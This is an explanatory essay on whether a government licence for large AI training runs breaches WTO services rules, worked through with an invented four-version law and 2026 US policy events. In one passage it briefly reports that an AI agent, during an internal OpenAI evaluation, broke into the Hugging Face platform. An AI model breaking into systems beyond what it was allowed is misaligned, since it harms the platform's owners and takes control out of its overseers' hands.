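# Whether licensing large AI training runs for safety is a restriction on competition under trade law

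## What trade law limits, and why an AI training licence comes up against it

Developers make an artificial intelligence (AI) model with a training run, which is a very large computation over data. The size of the run gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be. Some AI safety proposals would require companies to get a training licence from a government before starting any run above a certain size. This rule might leave only a handful of companies at the top of the industry, and some of those shut out would be foreign. Governments have promised each other in trade treaties, above all those of the World Trade Organization (WTO), not to keep foreign companies out in certain ways, and a training licence could break one of those promises.

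No tribunal is known to have ruled on such a licence, so an invented law has to stand in for a real one. Suppose a country forbids any training run of more than 10^26 operations without a licence. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and a cut-off of this kind is a compute threshold. Twelve companies apply, some domestic and some foreign. The law comes in four versions:

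- Version A sets safety criteria and no cap. Every applicant that meets the criteria gets a licence.
- Version B allows at most five licences, however many of the twelve are safe.
- Version C sets no cap, but its criteria cost so much to meet that only four applicants qualify.
- Version D grants no licence to anyone until a regulator is satisfied that such training is safe.

Is this law a restriction on competition in the sense that trade law uses? And if it is, can the safety purpose justify it?

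In the everyday sense, the licence restricts competition. Of the twelve companies that want to train large models, at most five may do so under Version B, four under Version C and none under Version D. Even Version A makes entry more expensive. But the trade treaties do not generally prohibit restricting competition. A government that objects to the licence has to show that it breaches a specific prohibition, and those prohibitions are not based on how much competition remains.

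The WTO treaty that matters most here is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since 1995. It applies to "measures", which include any law, rule, procedure or administrative decision. Measures can come from "central, regional or local governments", or from private bodies using powers a government has delegated to them (treaty text reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025). A licence required by California would therefore count as a measure, as would one required by the US federal government. So would a private testing organisation's decision to reject an applicant, if a government had given it that power.

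### Trade law and competition law

Competition law, or antitrust law in American usage, deals mainly with companies. It forbids rivals to fix prices or divide up markets, it limits what a dominant company may do to smaller ones, and it lets authorities block some mergers. If five AI companies agreed among themselves to keep the other seven out, they would be breaking the competition law of most large economies. If a parliament gets the same result by passing Version B, competition law in most places has no grip on it. (A few systems, such as those of the EU and Australia, do test their own governments' restrictions.)

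Trade law seems a natural place for a rule against state restrictions on competition, because it binds governments. Governments have tried more than once to bring competition into it, without much success. Anderson, Kovacic and colleagues (2018), in *Competition Policy, Trade and the Global Economy*, trace the attempts back to the Havana Charter of 1948, the founding document of a trade organisation that was never created. One of its chapters dealt with business practices that "restrain competition, limit access to markets, or foster monopolistic control". That chapter concerned the conduct of commercial enterprises, private or public, and would not obviously have applied to a legislature that capped the number of firms for reasons of its own. The United States did not ratify the charter. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) survived, but it covers goods and has no section on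 anti-competitive practices as such.

The WTO replaced the GATT system in 1995 but had no comprehensive competition rules either. In 2001 its members put competition policy on the agenda of a new round of negotiations, with the EU as the main advocate. Developing countries mostly opposed the idea because they lacked negotiators for it and feared losing some of their freedom to set domestic policy. Parts of the US administration were also wary, since a treaty might have constrained American antitrust enforcers. Members reached no consensus at a conference in Cancún in 2003, and they dropped the topic. Meanwhile, national competition laws spread. Anderson and colleagues count about 135 countries with active competition regimes in 2018, compared with about 50 WTO members in the late 1990s.

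Trade law has a set of narrow bans rather than a general ban on restricting competition. *The General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2022), an introduction by the WTO secretariat, describes three that could apply to a training licence. A government may not keep certain listed limits, including limits on the number of suppliers, in a service sector it has promised to open. It may not discriminate between foreign countries or, where it has promised equal treatment, between foreign and domestic companies. And in the sectors it has opened, its licensing requirements may not undermine its promises by being opaque or more burdensome than necessary.

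GATS does not ban monopolies as such. A government may make one company the only supplier of a service, provided that the arrangement treats all foreign countries alike and respects the government's commitments.

Each WTO member lists those promises, known as specific commitments, in its own schedule, sector by sector. Some members have opened very few sectors and others a great many, so the same licensing law could be a breach in one country and lawful in another.

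Where a commitment exists, the ban on quotas covers even those that treat local and foreign companies equally. The WTO describes four of the six listed kinds of limit, including the cap on suppliers, as not necessarily discriminatory. Version B could therefore be a breach even if the regulator gave its five licences to the five safest applicants in the world without considering their nationality.

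Version C leaves four companies in the market, fewer than Version B allows, and an economist would probably call it the tighter restriction. But its text, unlike Version B's, contains no number. Whether that difference in form should decide the matter is one of the hard questions about the quota rule.

### Coverage, breach, exception, security

A WTO tribunal would assess the invented law in stages. It would first decide whether the law affects trade in a service and whether the country has made a commitment that covers it. The first point may be in doubt, because a company training a model for its own use may not yet be selling anything. The complaining government would then have to show that the licence falls under one of the prohibitions. If it succeeds, the defending government may plead an exception. Article XIV of GATS excuses measures necessary for certain aims, including the protection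 of human life and health, provided they are not a cover for arbitrary discrimination or protectionism. A separate clause on essential security interests is worded to leave more to the judgement of the government that relies on it.

The order matters because it determines who has to prove what, and when safety comes into the argument. If the country has made no commitment that covers AI training, even Version B, a bare cap, does not breach the quota rule, and the government never has to show that five developers are safer than twelve. If the commitment exists and the cap breaches it, the government has to prove both that it adopted the cap for safety and that it needed the cap.

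Under Versions A and C, part of the argument about safety comes early, at the stage of breach, because breaching the rule against needless burdens depends on whether the criteria are heavier than they need to be.

### Who can complain, and what a loss means

The seven companies that miss out under Version B cannot bring a WTO case themselves, because only member governments can. The International Trade Administration, a US agency, tells American exporters that they must work through their own government. *Enforcement of Multilateral Trade Regulation by Nonstate Actors* contrasts this with investment treaties, thousands of which let a foreign investor sue a state directly, and concludes that private enforcement of WTO law is unlikely to arrive soon. A refused developer therefore has to persuade its home government to bring the case, and that government may have a licensing law of its own that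 it does not want challenged.

A government can complain without proving that it has lost any trade. A 2015 WTO brochure gives the example of the dispute over the EU's banana imports, in which the United States was a complainant although it exported no bananas to the EU. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a breach creates a presumption of harm, which the defending government has to rebut.

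The two governments first hold consultations. If these do not settle the dispute within 60 days, the complainant may ask for a panel, normally of three people, to hear the case. The defendant can block the first request but not the second, because at the second meeting only a consensus against the panel can stop it. On 24 November 2026, the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs, as the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports. Brazil may ask again.

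Losing a WTO dispute does not strike the law down. The dispute rules first call for the government to withdraw the offending measure. Compensation between the governments is a stopgap for when immediate withdrawal is impracticable. The last resort is retaliation, in which the complainant, with the WTO's authorisation, suspends some of its own trade promises to the loser. According to the WTO brochure, governments generally get between 8 and 15 months to comply, and retaliation must equal the trade affected. For example, members have authorised the EU to take countermeasures against the United States in a dispute over olives (*WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*, a WTO notice reposted by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics).

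So a government that loses a dispute over Version B could remove the cap, or keep it and lose trade elsewhere. No one knows how much trade it would lose. Losses on olives can be estimated from past shipments, but a company that never got permission to train its model has no sales of that model to measure.

### Rulings since the Appellate Body stopped working

Until 2019 a government that lost before a panel could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, a standing group of seven people who acted as judges. The United States blocked new appointments, and the body ran out of members. At a meeting in May 2026 the EU said that since 11 December 2019 the WTO has no longer guaranteed a binding, two-stage resolution of disputes, according to *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The United States complains that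 the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and in October 2026 it listed 56 examples. In November it rejected, for the 102nd time, a proposal to fill the vacancies, which Colombia put forward on behalf of 132 members. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the body to remain inactive for years.

Because the WTO's Appellate Body is not functioning, a member that loses a dispute can block the ruling by appealing it. A panel report becomes binding when the members adopt it, which they do almost automatically, but they cannot adopt it until any appeal is over, and there is no one to hear the appeal. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, says the judgment "goes into the void" (The Jakarta Post, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*, 2026). The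 United States did this in February 2026, when it appealed a panel ruling on tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026).

Some WTO members have set up a substitute for appeals among themselves, the *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (MPIA, 2020). Participants promise not to stall disputes with each other by appealing to the non-functioning Appellate Body. Instead, the party that wants to appeal asks the panel to pause just before it publishes its report, then appeals to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. The arbitrators decide only questions of law and aim to finish in 90 days. Their award is final, and no member can block it because it doesn't need to be adopted by the membership. The ordinary rules on compliance and retaliation then apply.

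Cambodia's entry in 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 WTO members, covering 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada are members. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (March 2026) does not list the United States, India or South Korea as participants.

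Whether a dispute over the invented law would end in a binding ruling therefore depends largely on which government adopted it. If the EU adopted Version B and Canada or China complained, the ruling would be binding. If the United States adopted it and lost before the panel, it could appeal and keep the ruling from becoming binding. A government that lost to the United States could do the same.

WTO law still has effect outside the MPIA. Despite the paralysis, members had brought 55 new cases by October 2026. In the two years to March 2026, they adopted five panel reports without any appeal and settled eight other disputes themselves, according to *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a WTO press release carried by EIN Presswire. Only two appeals had gone through the MPIA by then. A panel report can also be useful before members adopt it.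 China and Türkiye have had a report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles since July 2026, and have repeatedly asked members to put off considering it while they look for a settlement.

The Appellate Body's older reports still carry weight, including its 2005 report on American restrictions on online gambling, the leading decision on quotas in services. A panel on the training licence would almost certainly start from that report, whatever the United States thinks of the Appellate Body. In the reform talks, members are discussing whether to make panel reports final. If they agreed, the United States could no longer block a panel's ruling on a training licence by appealing it, and the ruling would bind it like any other member.

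## How a training licence can leave only a few developers

A licensing law can reduce how many of the twelve applicants can train large models with a cap, as Version B does, or less visibly through cost, nationality requirements, delay and the regulator's judgement.

### Where the applicants drop out

Under Version B the regulator may have to choose among companies that all deserve a licence, and any method of choosing favours some of them. First come, first served favours companies that can prepare their paperwork quickly, and an auction favours the richest. Even a ranking by safety record favours companies that have already trained large models, because the others don't have much of a record. The cap also becomes more restrictive over time, because more companies can afford a run of 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper, while the number of licences stays at five.

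Suppose Version A requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities, protect the model against theft, and have a proven way to halt the run. If all twelve developers meet these criteria, the law costs them some money but excludes nobody.

Some licensing criteria can exclude careful developers. If everyone with access to the model needs a security clearance, and the state clears only its own citizens, a foreign developer with engineers from a dozen countries fails however careful it is. If the law requires only that the regulator be "satisfied" with an applicant's safety, two equally careful companies may get different answers, and the one refused can't point to a fixed criterion that it met.

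Delay can also leave only a few developers. A regulator that can assess three applications a year (an invented figure) needs four years to assess twelve, and by then the first three licence holders' models are long out of date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the staffing problem for a proposed American check on models before release. That check would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the AI testing centre in the US Commerce Department, allowed. Too few staff would weaken that check, whereas in Version A, where nobody may train without an answer, they would create a long queue.

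Version D stops everyone from training, but the invented law doesn't cover existing models, so they stay on the market. A company that finished its run a month before the law took effect can go on selling the strongest model in the country, and no newcomer may train a rival to it. How long this lasts depends on what the regulator requires. If it requires test results that a careful company can supply, Version D may become Version A after a year or two. If it requires a proof of safety that nobody yet knows how to give, the pause has no end date.

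### A fixed cost, worked through

Version C excludes companies because it is expensive to comply with. Suppose, using invented figures, that every licence holder has to run a secure data centre, pay outside testers and employ its own inspectors, and that this costs $400 million a year whatever the company's size. Suppose also that each applicant makes a profit of 20% of its revenue before these costs. The licence is then worth having only for a company with revenue above $2 billion, since 20% of $2 billion is $400 million. In general, with a fixed cost F and a profit margin m before that cost, a company needs revenue above F/m.

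| Applicant | Annual revenue | Profit before licence costs | Profit after licence costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | $40 billion | $8 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Second | $20 billion | $4 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Third | $6 billion | $1.2 billion | $800 million |
| Fourth | $3 billion | $600 million | $200 million |
| Fifth | $1.5 billion | $300 million | loss of $100 million |
| Sixth to twelfth | under $1.5 billion | under $300 million | larger losses |

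Four companies stay and eight drop out. All four pay the same amount, but it takes 5% of the largest company's profit and two thirds of the fourth's. Some customers of the eight will move to the four, which will make the cost a smaller share of their profits. If the regulator later doubled the cost of the requirements to $800 million, the cut-off would rise to $4 billion and the fourth company would drop out too, even though no official had decided how many developers there should be. A charge of 2% of revenue would instead leave all twelve companies in profit.

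In practice, a company below the cut-off might still apply, because investors sometimes fund losses for years. A safety regulator could also argue that the cost rightly excludes some companies. If the fifth company cannot afford to protect its model from thieves, the regulator has a reason unrelated to size to refuse it a licence.

### The American measures of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. Officials use a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model", and the order gave agencies 60 days to work out what that term covers. It asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine such models before other trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the order stops short of formal licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial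 Intelligence* (2026). Under one clause, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, against the American developer Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the department barred the company from distributing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. The ban applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) adds that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic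 found the order too complex to enforce customer by customer, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said officials had not given it detailed written support for their position. Amazon, which develops its own AI models, had reportedly told the administration about the jailbreak. Whatever Amazon's motives, the episode shows how a regulator with wide discretion may end up acting on information from an applicant's competitor.

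The shutdown lasted some weeks. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that the public could use Fable again by 17 July. Anthropic had negotiated privately with the White House to get the controls lifted. The model came back with new guardrails that send requests to weaker models more often.

OpenAI had an easier time. At the government's request, it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June instead of launching it openly. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

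Critics on both left and right call this licensing. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress article, argues that no single step creates a licensing regime but that together they amount to one. Londoño calls it a "licensing system in disguise" and says it is worse in some ways than an open one, since a statute would at least bring public reasons and a chance to appeal. Their agreement on the description carries some weight because they differ on policy. Londoño thinks pre-approval of AI models is undesirable in any form, while Conner accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, with safeguards.

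Still, the evidence comes from two companies in one summer. OpenAI's delay is a good sign that the government can hold a model back just by asking. Londoño also argues that companies that skip the voluntary tests will likely face retaliation, but the Anthropic case fits that claim less well, because taking part did not protect the company. By its own account, Anthropic had worked with officials on testing and had received assurances that the model was safe.

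This arrangement is closest to Version A of the invented law with the criteria kept secret, except that it controls release instead of training. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August. On 13 October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that in September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relies mostly on voluntary steps such as safety audits.

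### Bills in Congress, and the difference between release and training

Several bills would give the government statutory power to block models, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most prominent. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, is the clearest licence of the three because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

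The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also make companies set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Computing power would presumably be one such input, so this provision comes closer than anything in the MONITOR Act to controlling training. Most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, though emergency orders could start almost at once. Jacobs describes the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

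The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the first version, from July, would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike such a suspension, which comes after something has gone wrong, a licence is required before training starts.

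*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the proposal most similar to Version D. It would permanently ban developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence", which includes systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules and review processes. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Development could be held up for much longer under Version D, because the regulator would have to be convinced and not just ready. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describes the bill as unlikely to pass.

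The approval powers in these proposals apply once a company has finished a model, except in the Sanders–Casar pause and parts of the SAFE AI Act. The invented law applies before the model exists.

A company that fails at the release stage still has its model, so it can add safeguards and try again, as Anthropic did with Fable. A company without a training licence has no model to fix. But a release rule lets a company spend heavily on training before it learns whether it may sell the result. A newcomer with one model may not survive a refusal that a developer with many products can. The risk of refusal could therefore deter smaller companies from training, even though the rule allows any company to do so.

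The two rules also affect different foreign companies. A release rule applies to every model on sale in the country, including models trained abroad. A training licence mainly covers runs inside the country, so a foreign developer could train at home and still sell its model in the country unless another rule prevented it. The licence hurts foreign companies that want to train inside the country, and suppliers abroad that would have sold them computing or staff time remotely. Selling a model to customers is easier to recognise as trade than training one.

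Supporters of a training licence can fairly argue that a release rule comes too late for some dangers. In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, an agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the agent used a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems to be shut down, but it covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured tests.

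### Does a licence entrench the leaders?

Much of the case for licensing rests on distrust of self-regulation. In a letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. But a government could impose these standards, and the independent audits the groups also requested, without requiring licences, so the letter supports only part of the case for licensing.

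Representative Pramila Jayapal goes further and makes her case partly on competition grounds. Her proposed charter system, which is not yet a bill, would require AI companies to get a federal charter, with Congress approving those worth $1 billion or more. The charter would bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, so that chip and cloud companies could not control the models that depend on them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the idea and compared AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators. A licence can therefore carry conditions that help newcomers, but requiring a vote in Congress would give legislators very wide discretion over which large companies may operate.

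Opponents expect any such system to benefit established companies. Londoño predicts regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, and expects officials to punish firms that are out of political favour. The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism, imagining a president who holds back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, warns that the audits and data-sharing in the bipartisan House bill could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

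Support for rules from some leading companies proves little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models. When the heads of several leading developers backed a slowdown this September, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". An opponent of licensing could answer that these leaders expected their companies to survive the rules they called for, though they may simply have been frightened.

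Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act reply that a law can spare small companies. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* describes the July version as placing duties on companies with substantial AI research spending and leaving smaller innovators alone. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes duties that rise in steps. All frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, would publish a report on each new model. Large ones would also report catastrophic risks, and very large ones would have further duties towards independent verifiers. In the worked example, the cost would then grow with the company instead of being fixed.

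This works well for companies that never intend to compete at the top. It helps less if a company is trying to become the next frontier developer, because the heavier duties begin just as it starts to catch up. The invented law lacks even this relief, because its compute threshold applies to a training run regardless of the company's size. The fifth applicant, with revenue of $1.5 billion, needs the same licence as the first.

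How much entrenchment matters also depends on how many companies could train frontier models if no licence were required, and by most counts there are few. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, and that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also developing frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act covered companies with a frontier model and at least $500 million in annual revenue. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that draft would cover.

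The field became this concentrated without a training licence, but a licence could make the concentration last. Suppose the United States adopted Version B and gave its five licences to the five companies that Hendrix names. This would barely affect the market leaders, but Microsoft, Nvidia, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI could not train above the threshold in the United States, and China would have a reason to complain.

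## Whether trade rules cover the training of AI models

China has reason to complain about a five-licence law, but it has a legal claim only if the treaties cover what the law restricts. It would have to show that training a model is trade in a service, or that a limit on training affects such trade. For most of the useful claims, it would also have to show that a specific commitment covers the service.

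### Goods, services and model weights

Goods fall under the GATT and services under GATS. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and it reaches customers in several ways. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and charge for answers, which looks like a service. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and WTO members have never settled whether a download is a good or a service. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the GATT would probably apply to a model built into a car, because a physical product is involved.

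The two treaties can apply side by side, as the Appellate Body accepted in disputes over magazines and bananas that the Jean Monnet Program (2006) uses as teaching cases. But the GATT would be of little use against the invented law, which stops a computation and holds up nothing at the border. (A ban on exporting AI chips is another matter, since chips are goods.)

The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (1995) does not define "service", but it covers "any service in any sector" except those that governments supply on a non-commercial basis and without competitors. That exception might apply to a state laboratory training a model for its own police force, but it would not apply to a company selling access to a model.

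### Whether training itself is a service

A company that trains a model for a paying customer, or rents out computers on which someone else trains, is clearly selling a service, and a training licence restricts that sale directly. The usual case at the frontier is harder because a developer trains a model for itself and starts selling access months later, so it has no customer when the law stops it from training.

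GATS can still cover that developer. Under the treaty, supplying a service includes producing it, and training is arguably how a developer produces the service it will sell. The treaty also applies to any measure "affecting" trade in services, and the Appellate Body read that word broadly in the banana dispute. A law that changes the conditions in which foreign companies compete can therefore come under GATS even if it doesn't regulate sales. The effect would be easy to show, because a developer that is not allowed to train large models will soon have nothing competitive to offer.

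The complainant must show that the licence affects trade in services. In 2000, in a dispute over Canada's import duties on cars, the Appellate Body overturned a panel's finding under GATS because the panel had not properly examined whether the duties affected trade in services. A hedge fund that trains a model only to guide its own trades sells no AI service, so its government would have to argue that the licence affects the fund's financial services.

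For goods, it has long been controversial whether an importing country may judge a product by how it was made, but Chander (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* that regulation of services often looks at the provider and the process, because the quality of an audit or an engineer's calculation is hard to see in the result. If that is right, a training licence is a normal kind of services regulation, which supports a government's freedom to adopt one but also places it under GATS.

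### The four modes of supply

GATS sorts trade in services into four modes, according to where the supplier and the customer are. Governments make a separate promise for each.

| Mode | What happens | Example involving a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-border supply | Only the service crosses the border | A data centre abroad rents computing to a domestic developer |
| 2. Consumption abroad | The customer goes to the supplier's country | A domestic developer sets up a project abroad and buys its computing there |
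| 3. Commercial presence | The supplier sets up in the customer's country | A foreign developer's local subsidiary applies for a licence |
| 4. Presence of natural persons | The supplier sends people | Foreign engineers come to work on the run |

A training licence restricts mode 3 most directly, because a foreign developer that wants to train in the country normally needs a company or a branch there. Modes 1 and 2 matter only if the law also covers runs that domestic companies carry out on computers abroad. If the law doesn't cover those runs, foreign data centres may even gain business from it.

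Governments have promised least in mode 4. The United States' *Schedule of Specific Commitments* (1994) makes mode 4 commitments only for listed groups, including managers and specialists whom a company transfers from abroad and up to 65,000 people a year in skilled occupations and fashion modelling. A rule that only citizens may work on a licensed training run would therefore be hard to challenge on behalf of foreign engineers. A foreign company's subsidiary that needs those engineers could still argue under mode 3 that the rule favours its domestic rivals.

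### What the schedules promise

A member's schedule is a table of the sectors it chose to list. For each sector, one column covers market access, meaning limits such as quotas, and another covers national treatment, meaning equal treatment of foreign and domestic companies. An entry of "None" means no limitations, so it is the fullest promise a member can make. "Unbound" means the member has made no promise. A member can also write in a particular restriction it wants to keep.

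Most WTO members described their sectors using a list that the WTO's predecessor drew up in 1991, based on a United Nations classification (CPC). Neither mentions AI. AI would most likely fall under computer services, which include data processing, or research and development services. Chander counts at least 77 countries that have made full or partial commitments on data processing.

Soprana argues that AI sold on its own should be classified as data processing, because computation gives it its essential character. Where AI is only a component, the service keeps its ordinary classification, so software that reads medical scans is a health service. Training fits data processing quite well, because it is a huge computation over data. But it could also fairly be described as research, because the developer is trying to create a capability that nobody has had before.

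A service can have only one class, and the CPC's rule is to prefer the more specific description. In a 2012 ruling on card payments in China, a panel doubted that it was easy to tell which description was more specific. It instead found that the activities formed one integrated service and classified them together. If a panel saw training a model and selling access to it as one integrated service, both would probably count as computer services. If it treated them separately, it might well classify training as research.

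Whether AI training counts as a computer service or as research and development could decide a case against the United States. Its 1994 schedule sets no limits on market access or national treatment under modes 1, 2 and 3 for computer services other than airline reservation systems. The schedule's list of business services goes from B, computer services, to D, real estate, and omits C, research and development.

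The United States later agreed to add research and development services to its commitments, as compensation for withdrawing a promise on gambling. The Office of the US Trade Representative, USTR (2007), announced this settlement with Canada, the EU and Japan in December 2007. The offer excluded research financed even partly with public money, according to USTR's *Q&A on Impact of U.S. Compensation Offer in GATS Article XXI Negotiations*. The offer would bind the United States in a dispute over private training runs only if the country had formally changed its schedule of commitments.

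China's *Schedule of Specific Commitments on Services* has the same gap between B and D. It fully opens data processing and "time-sharing", the old term for renting out computer capacity, in modes 1, 2 and 3. Foreign companies can offer programming only through joint ventures. The schedule also lists online data processing under telecommunications, where it caps the foreign share of a joint venture at 50%. A foreign developer refused a licence in China would therefore want a panel to classify training as data processing, while the Chinese government would have reason to classify it as research, programming or telecommunications.

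The European Union's *Schedule of Specific Commitments* (2019) covers 25 states, including the United Kingdom but not Bulgaria, Romania and Croatia, which joined the EU later. It contains a general reservation for public utilities, which governments may hand to a monopoly or to a few companies with exclusive rights. An explanatory note excludes computer services from this reservation. If training counts as a computer service, then, the EU could not defend Version B by declaring frontier AI a public utility. In the services negotiations of the 2000s, the European Communities, as the EU was then called at the WTO, attached to its offer a proposed understanding of what computer services cover. The understanding "clarifies – but does not modify" the class.

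The EU looks less exposed on research. The note on public utilities mentions research in the social sciences and humanities, which is a poor fit for training a model. Individual member states also kept restrictions. Cyprus, for instance, reserved the right to limit foreign ownership of a company, normally to 49%. Both the EU and the United States kept the freedom to subsidize research, so either could give domestic developers cheap public computing without breaking a promise of equal treatment.

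The United Kingdom was covered by the EU's schedule of services commitments until it prepared its own. According to the UK government's *Liam Fox submits services schedule to WTO*, the new schedule is intended to replicate the existing commitments. A case against a British licence would therefore probably start from the same commitments as a case against an EU licence.

Suppose a panel classified training as research, and the licensing country had promised to open computer services but not research. The complainant could still argue that the licence damages the service it has a right to supply, which is selling access to models. Chander argues that a promise on a finished service should cover its inputs. Otherwise a government could admit foreign medical diagnosis companies and then require them to use domestic AI.

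The WTO's 2001 scheduling guidelines count against this argument. Under them, a commitment does not give a supplier the right to supply "uncommitted services which are inputs to the committed service". Chander reads this restriction as applying only to inputs supplied for purposes other than the committed service. On that reading, a developer is protected when it trains a model for its own service, but not when it trains models for other companies under contract.

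The duty to treat all foreign countries alike applies in every sector, even where a member has made no commitments, unless the member has listed an exemption or has a broad enough trade agreement with the favoured country. A government with no commitments on AI could cap the number of licences at five, but it could not give them to British developers and refuse equally safe Chinese ones merely because they are Chinese.

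### Promises made in the 1990s

The fastest computer in 1994 performed somewhat more than 10^11 operations a second. At 10^11, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 30 million years. It is reasonable to ask whether a government that opened its data processing market to foreign suppliers that year promised anything about such runs.

WTO rulings suggest that a country's commitments can cover services that were not feasible when it made them, which could include AI training. China once argued that its promise on distributing sound recordings covered only physical discs. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's terms were "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time", and that they could cover electronic distribution even if it was not feasible when China joined. The panel in the American gambling case had already found that cross-border supply includes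 delivery over the internet unless a schedule excludes it. Lawyers call this principle technological neutrality.

Governments disagree about how far existing trade commitments cover services that use new technology. According to Soprana, the EU and Australia maintained in WTO committee meetings that new technology mostly brings new ways of delivering old services, while China argued that it had created new services, such as cloud computing. That argument would be awkward for China if it challenged Version B by relying on an old commitment on data processing.

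An informal 1997 WTO note listed several ways to identify a new service. A service might be new because the UN classification has no entry for it, because the technology did not exist at the time, or because negotiators had not foreseen it. Large training runs look new on the last two tests but less so on the first, because the classification's "data processing" category is broad enough to include them.

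Critics point out that the words "technological neutrality" appear nowhere in GATS. The phrase comes from a 1997 note on telecommunications. Soprana discusses Petros Mavroidis, who warns that a ruling can replace a negotiation that governments could have held, and Thomas Streinz, who suggests reconsidering the principle when a technology transforms the whole economy. Soprana is concerned that stretching old promises could leave governments less room to deal with the risks of AI.

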